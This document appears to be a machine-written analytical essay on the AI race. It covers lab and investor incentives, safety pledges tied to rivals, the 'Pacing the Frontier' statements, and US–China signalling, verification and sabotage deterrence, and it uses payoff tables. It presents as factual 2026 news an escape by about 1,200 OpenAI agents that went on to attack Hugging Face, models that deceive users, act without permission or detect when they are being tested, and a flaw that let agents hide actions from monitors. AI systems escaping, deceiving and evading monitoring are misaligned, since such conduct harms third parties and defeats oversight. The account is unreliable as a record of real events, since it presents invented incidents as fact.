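The leading American AI companies answer to the same government and courts, so nothing like the dispute over Taiwan divides them. They also know each other well because staff move between them. Dario Amodei, for example, worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival. We would therefore expect misread intentions to cause less racing among them than between Washington and Beijing. Between July and December 2026, the heads of several companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, so we can compare their stated wishes with their actions.

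### Competing for customers and investors

Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and draw away its customers, investors and researchers. The rivals would gain from this even if they wished the company no harm, so part of the rivalry is an ordinary conflict of interest.

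AI companies are earning and raising very large sums, and their investors expect growth. In August Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and in September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, both citing unnamed sources. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had been profitable for two straight quarters and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

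Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100 (all numbers here are invented). Each gets 50 if both hold back or both race, but a company that races alone gets 70 and leaves its rival 30. Racing also risks an accident that would hurt both. If the danger is small, each company's expected loss from an accident is 10 when one races and 15 when both do. If the danger is large, the losses are 25 and 30. The table shows A's share minus its expected loss.

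| A's payoff from | Small danger | Large danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 50 | 50 |
| Racing alone | 60 | 45 |
| Both racing | 35 | 20 |
| Holding back alone | 20 | 5 |

When the danger is small, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, because gaining B's customers would outweigh the added risk. When the danger is large, they are in an assurance game, and A should hold back if it is at least 75% confident that B will too. A mistaken belief about B can therefore cause A to race only when the danger is large.

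### Distrust among the founders

Fear of a rival's intentions helped create some of these companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Early in 2016 Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news. These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

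In September 2017 two other OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They then objected to a plan for the company that would have let Musk become a dictator.

The emails show what OpenAI's founders thought of Hassabis, so they cannot establish whether he intended any such thing. Mistaken or not, their fear led them to start a competitor to DeepMind. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Musk founded xAI. Both men had worked with their new competitors. More information might not have reassured them, because people who know each other well sometimes have good reasons for distrust.

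### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both take rivals into account. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its own protections at a higher level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

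OpenAI's provision still seems to be in force. Rodriguez listed it among the company's rules later in 2026, although Axios had reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite them. Anthropic's position is less clear. In November Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he sees no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

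OpenAI and Anthropic can each apply their policies without knowing what their rivals want. OpenAI has to judge what another company has released, and Anthropic has to judge how far ahead it is. Misjudging a rival's conduct or progress could still lead a company to loosen its safeguards, which is why OpenAI's promise to check first matters.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also cooperated while competing. In 2025 each let the other test its models, with some safety filters relaxed, for problems such as sabotage, flattery and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

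### A public call to slow down

About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

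On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The text, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

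Critics quickly replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported. But in both columns of the table above, a company that stops while its rival continues gets the worst result, so a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop first.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face might do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

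- Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". The blogger Alberto also lists Hassabis as a supporter in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide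 slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

The supporters of pacing may have agreed on less than it seemed. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Altman could endorse the word without accepting any particular limit on OpenAI.

### What the companies did next

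The table shows the main decisions that followed. Its sources are OpenAI's list of releases, ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) and, for Anthropic's September release, a Reuters report.

| Date (2026) | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models |
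| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Withheld its planned flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumed training |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Released four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Said it had delayed training its next model and put general releases of new frontier models on hold |

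OpenAI had specific problems to fix. It paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed after tightening its security. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more prone to deceive users and act without their permission, according to *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. But Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had said they could not determine whether it was safe, partly because it could often detect when it was being tested.

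Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if Anthropic had not made enough progress on security and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

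Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach dangerous levels of capability, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, it said, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove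 confidential information.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, although a group of evaluators had argued publicly that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed they had lost their jobs over their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

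On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but judges that they provide less access than Altman promised.

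Outside reviews can still uncover problems a company would prefer not to publicize. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, reported finding a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified this.

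### Why agreement did not stop the race

The executives' agreement may have been cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and that the speaker loses nothing by making. If so, we would expect the companies to weaken any promise that became burdensome and otherwise carry on as before. The evaluators' contracts and the steady releases fit this prediction. Google's record fits it especially well, since Hassabis supported Amodei in September and Google released four frontier models soon afterwards.

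Executives may also have had selfish reasons to call for a slowdown. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. The American Conservative argues that new rules would help Anthropic by burdening young companies more than established ones. A company that cared only about its market position would therefore probably have made similar proposals, though this doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

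Empty talk does not easily explain why OpenAI withheld a flagship model or why Anthropic put off training its next one. But OpenAI's decisions followed security failures and bad test results, and even a company with no interest in slowing the industry might stop to repair a system that attacks other businesses or deceives its customers. This makes the autumn's events a weaker test of the companies' intentions. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because Amodei said no incident had triggered it, although his case for slowing down had rested partly on the July attack and similar incidents at Anthropic.

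The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for waiting.

If the companies wanted to slow down but did not trust each other, we would expect them to ask for verification and binding rules, and to hold back longer once these were in place. Amodei asked for both. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but he would accept 60 to 90 days if the law made everyone wait. Anthropic seems willing to wait longer if it can count on its rivals to do the same.

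A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also support such a law, because it would bind both companies. In the small-danger column of the table, each company gets 50 if both show restraint and only 35 if both race. We therefore can't infer from companies' support for regulation which game they are in.

We would learn more from seeing how a company acts when it knows that its rival has stopped, but there were few chances to see this in the autumn. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, too short for most rivals to change their plans. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that wanted to match its restraint would not have known when the pause ended. Anthropic disclosed its delay only on 30 November. Any rival that released a model during either period had probably begun preparing it much earlier.

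Competition for customers and with China may have kept the race going whatever the executives believed about each other. If so, we would expect each company to slow down only as much as it could without falling behind. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because he estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept their pace, six weeks would erase 12% to 23% of a lead of that size. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Even complete trust among the American companies would not remove that limit, although it would matter less if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, as Matt Sheehan suggests.

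Antitrust law could also prevent the companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they trusted each other. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts treat some agreements between competitors to limit output as automatically illegal, and that a good safety reason would probably not save one. Companies would face less legal risk if they shared safety research but each set its own timetable, because courts would be more likely to weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Each company can admit outside evaluators without any agreement with its rivals, which may be one reason that step came first. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action may discourage useful cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern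 the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Competition probably explains most of the racing that continued. It explains why the voluntary steps were small, why Google released what it did, and why the companies worried about trade secrets, all of which could have happened without any company misjudging a rival's aims. Distrust probably contributed too, since companies might have risked longer pauses if they could have verified each other's restraint. But much of that distrust is about what a rival will do under commercial pressure, and the companies may be right about that.

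Misjudged intentions could become more important if executives grow more afraid of the technology. A company that came to see the danger as large would no longer want to race if its rivals held back, so its choice would depend on what it expected them to do. The July attack may have made some executives more afraid. Anthropic's rivals now know that it has postponed its next model until at least January, so what they do before then will be better evidence of their intentions than anything they said in September.

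## Can either side show that it is not racing?

A government has reason to make peaceful statements whether or not it is racing, so they are almost no evidence of its intentions. Correcting a false belief about those intentions takes evidence that a racing government would be unwilling or unable to produce.

### What makes a gesture convincing

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, which makes it a security seeker. He argues that such a state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, an act that a greedy state would be reluctant to copy. He had already argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that this works if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

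Suppose B distrusts A and will race unless A reassures it. If both race, A's payoff is 4, as in the assurance game above. A thinks there is an even chance that B will hold back once reassured; otherwise, B will race whatever A does. A can give up a weapon that is useful mainly for attack. Doing so lowers A's payoff by 2 if A is a security seeker, because it keeps the weapon only as insurance, and by 5 if A is greedy, because it plans to use the weapon.

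Suppose also that A sees what B does before choosing. If the gesture works, a security-seeking A gets 10 from mutual restraint, which is 6 more than it gets from mutual racing. A greedy A betrays B and gets 12, which is 8 more than it gets from mutual racing. Since the gesture has an even chance of working, it is worth 3 on average to a security-seeking A and 4 to a greedy A. The table shows what happens if A gives up half as much or twice as much.

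| Size of concession | Cost to a security seeker | Cost to a greedy A | Who would make it if it could persuade B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 2.5 | Both |
| Full | 2 | 5 | Only the security seeker |
| Double | 4 | 10 | Neither |

The full concession should persuade B, but the half-sized one should not, because a greedy A would make that one too. If B takes advantage of the full concession and races anyway, A gets 2 instead of 4, which is still better than the 0 it would get by holding back alone.

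Even a large concession is convincing only if it hurts a greedy state more than a security seeker. A greedy state gains more from being trusted, so if the concession meant a loss of 3.5 for either type, only the greedy A would make it.

Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions. Evidence beyond such cases is scarce. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

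### Montgomery's objection

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) argues that states can rarely find a gesture like the full concession in the table. When attack has the advantage, it may be too dangerous for a peaceful state to give up weapons it badly needs. When defense has the advantage, both greedy and peaceful states adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make a very large concession to show that it is peaceful.

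Suppose the weapon in the example is worth only 2.5 to a greedy A because attacks seldom succeed. A would then have to give up more than 1.6 times as much to prove that it is not greedy. A security seeker would lose more than 3.2 by doing so, and the gesture is worth only 3 to it, so no concession would work.

Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage. This complicates Jervis's fourth world, where the forces look different but defense has the advantage. Peaceful states are safe there but may still struggle to prove that they are peaceful.

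One of Montgomery's cases is Khrushchev's troop cuts. Khrushchev was also boasting about his nuclear missiles, so an American could reasonably have thought he was only replacing one kind of force with another. A government that closed a military AI laboratory while its companies kept training larger models would raise the same suspicion.

### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

A country can watch some parts of a rival's AI programme from outside, but each leaves important questions open.

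| What outsiders can often observe | What it does not settle |
|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Whether the chips will train a new model or run services for customers |
| Data centres and their power use | What is running inside, and for what purpose |
| Published models | Whether the developer has a better one that it keeps to itself |
| Researchers' papers and job moves | What the researchers have stopped publishing |

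Algorithms are harder to observe than buildings. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less infrastructure than American companies used for their best models, partly thanks to better algorithms, so anyone who had judged the company by its chips would have underestimated it.

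Observers can also overestimate a rival. In a hypothetical from AI Frontiers, American analysts correctly count the advanced chips China is stockpiling but conclude that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

A costly signal is hard to design. Scrapping a large data centre would be easy to see, but a security seeker would lose nearly as much as a greedy state, because it too would forgo the income and research it expected from the building. A more selective gesture would be to stop training models above a certain size and use the chips to run existing ones. A security seeker would then give up some commercial progress, while a greedy state would give up its chance of a decisive advantage. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, so the rival would need another way to check.

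### Verifying limits on training

Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify a ban on developing superintelligence. In their view, such a project would need huge data centres that a rival could find by "national technical means", the arms control term for satellites and other tools that a country uses without anyone's permission. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors, and controls built into the chips, so that one method might catch what another missed. Two reviews they cite, both from late 2024, survey such methods.

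The more a country stands to lose by holding back alone, the more reliable the checks must be. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is holding back, and needs 57% confidence before it will do the same. Inspectors would catch 60% of secret projects, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time in a country that had none. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to 60%, which is enough for it to hold back. If A would lose 20 by holding back alone, as in an earlier example, it needs 89% confidence, and the inspectors would have to catch about 93% of secret projects. In either case, a false alarm would cut A's confidence to 10% or less and could start a race with an honest rival.

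The checks can also reveal military secrets. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but if they see too much, they may learn things that make the country easier to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns which missiles it does have. A country may prefer an expensive arms race to that exposure. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that it is the main reason arms control is rare.

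Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the conflict between transparency and security depends on the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. General AI has both problems, so Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all of it to fail. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would stand out from most civilian AI, and because no economy can depend on a system that does not yet exist. A country could protect many of its secrets by keeping its largest training centres away from the computers its armed forces use.

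Inspections can show that a side is not racing only if inspectors can recognise a superintelligence project. Companies already train very large general models for paying customers, and some say they hope these models will lead to superintelligence. An inspector might find the same chips and kind of training in a commercial project as in a race for a decisive advantage. Limiting the size of training runs would avoid the need to judge their purpose, but it would also restrict commercial work. Companies would probably resist inspection too, since OpenAI and Anthropic already worry about what outside evaluators might reveal to competitors.

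Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread one training run across many sites, or if better algorithms let them use far fewer chips. They consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than technology. Countries can already watch each other's data centres by satellite, but inspections and controls on chips would need the other side's consent. None of the agreements that Washington and Beijing announced between September and November 2026 limited AI training, so inspectors would have no limit to verify.

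### Threatening to sabotage the rival's project

A country that cannot verify its rival's restraint might try to enforce it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If either the United States or China came close to controlling superintelligence alone, the other would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes. Each would expect this, so neither would try. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping the project before it succeeds.

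MAIM is a form of deterrence, but it does not depend on the deterrence model's assumption that the rival is greedy and will treat restraint as weakness. The threat is against the rival's project, whatever the motives behind it. Two security seekers could threaten each other this way, each fearing what the other might do with superintelligence.

The threat of sabotage can work even if sabotage is far from certain to succeed. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 to A and mutual restraint is worth 10, so A would normally race. If sabotage would leave A with 2, A will prefer mutual restraint once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will find and wreck the project. The threat turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without changing what A wants.

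But the saboteur has to know when to act, and AI Frontiers argues that neither country can observe the other well enough to know. Algorithms are hard to see, and a breakthrough might come too fast for the rival to detect it and respond. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, many of them at more than one site. Each country could also spread false information to make itself look less advanced. Spies who watch a rival's progress can steal its methods too, which may speed up the race, and the monitoring may look like preparation for an attack.

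These doubts could produce a spiral. A government that is not close to superintelligence may fear that its rival believes it is close, and may attack first because it expects an attack. An accurate view of the rival's intentions would not help, since the problem is the government's belief about what the rival has concluded.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this objection. They wanted governments to develop ways to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody would attack a data centre that only served consumers. They also expected cyber espionage to be fairly easy, and AI to help with verification in the far future, when development might need less computing power or be less concentrated. AI Frontiers replies that these tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's answer supports threatening an attack better than it supports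 carrying one out. A modest chance of discovery may deter a project, but a government needs to be much surer of what is inside a data centre before bombing it.

A threat also has to come with a believable promise to spare the target if it complies. Even severe and credible threats can fail without one, according to *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don’t*, an article on coercion. If American hackers had already broken into China's data centres to prepare for sabotage, Beijing might reasonably expect an attack whether or not it held back, and would then gain little by holding back.

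### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the American team of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

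In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a weak signal of intentions, because a greedy government has as much reason as a peaceful one to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, and neither country could inspect the other's command systems. The statement may still have eased one fear by showing each government that the other recognised the danger. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

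The two governments tried again in September 2026. After their officials discussed AI during trade talks, they announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Washington called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise used nearly the same words. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

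Setting up a dialogue is easy, so it reveals little about either side's aims. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in long-running unofficial talks says that such a dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Using the incident channel could reveal more. A government trying to hide that it is racing would be reluctant to promptly report an accident in one of its own laboratories, because the report would expose a weakness and embarrass it.

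The channel could also fail when the two countries need it most. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. Defense officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, but the American side gave no details of any agreement.

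Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

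VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the meeting. A strict rule on human involvement could be a costly signal, because an army that planned to win by acting faster than its enemy would lose part of its advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to gain this kind of speed. But an army could satisfy the rule as Bessent described it by having an officer approve whatever the machine recommended, and outsiders could not tell.

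Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody said what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In Shenzhen he had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he repeated that whoever wins the race "wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Chinese economist Cui Fan concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That reading fits both the guardrails and the talk of winning, and it gives Beijing no reason to think the United States is slowing down.

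### Choosing a policy without knowing the rival

Glaser describes the usual policy toward a greedy state as building up military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening the rival. Each of these would frighten an insecure state. A government that does not know which kind of rival it faces can look for policies that help if the rival is one kind and do limited harm if it is the other. Four such policies are available to both the United States and China.

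| Policy | Cost if the rival is greedy | Cost if the rival is a security seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Make a limited concession, then wait for a response | The rival keeps the benefit and goes on racing | The rival may miss the gesture or doubt it, so trust grows slowly |
| Improve monitoring and offer mutual inspections | Inspectors may learn secrets that help the rival | A false alarm could start a race |
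| Protect nuclear forces and computer networks | Some of the money and effort may fail to stop a determined attacker | The rival may mistake the protection for preparation to attack |
| Threaten a specific response to a specific act | The rival may hide the act or decide to risk it | The threat may frighten a rival that was already holding back |

A limited concession needs much less trust than full restraint. In the example at the start of this section, a security seeker would gain on average from giving up the weapon if it thought there was at least a one in three chance that B would respond. In the original assurance game, it needed 57% confidence before holding back altogether. In an AI race, a country might delay one large training run for a fixed period and let its rival's inspectors confirm the delay. If the rival did not respond, the run could go ahead.

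Protecting nuclear forces makes such concessions safer, because a country that can survive coming second loses less by holding back alone. Making missile submarines harder to find protects them without threatening anyone, but a missile shield could frighten a peaceful rival into racing, for the reason Jervis gave.

A threat is less likely to provoke a security seeker if only a clearly stated act would trigger it. A warning that the United States would respond to an attack on its data centres would not require a peaceful China to change its behaviour. A promise to prevent China from ever catching up in AI would threaten a peaceful China as much as a greedy one, and neither could avoid the threat by showing restraint.
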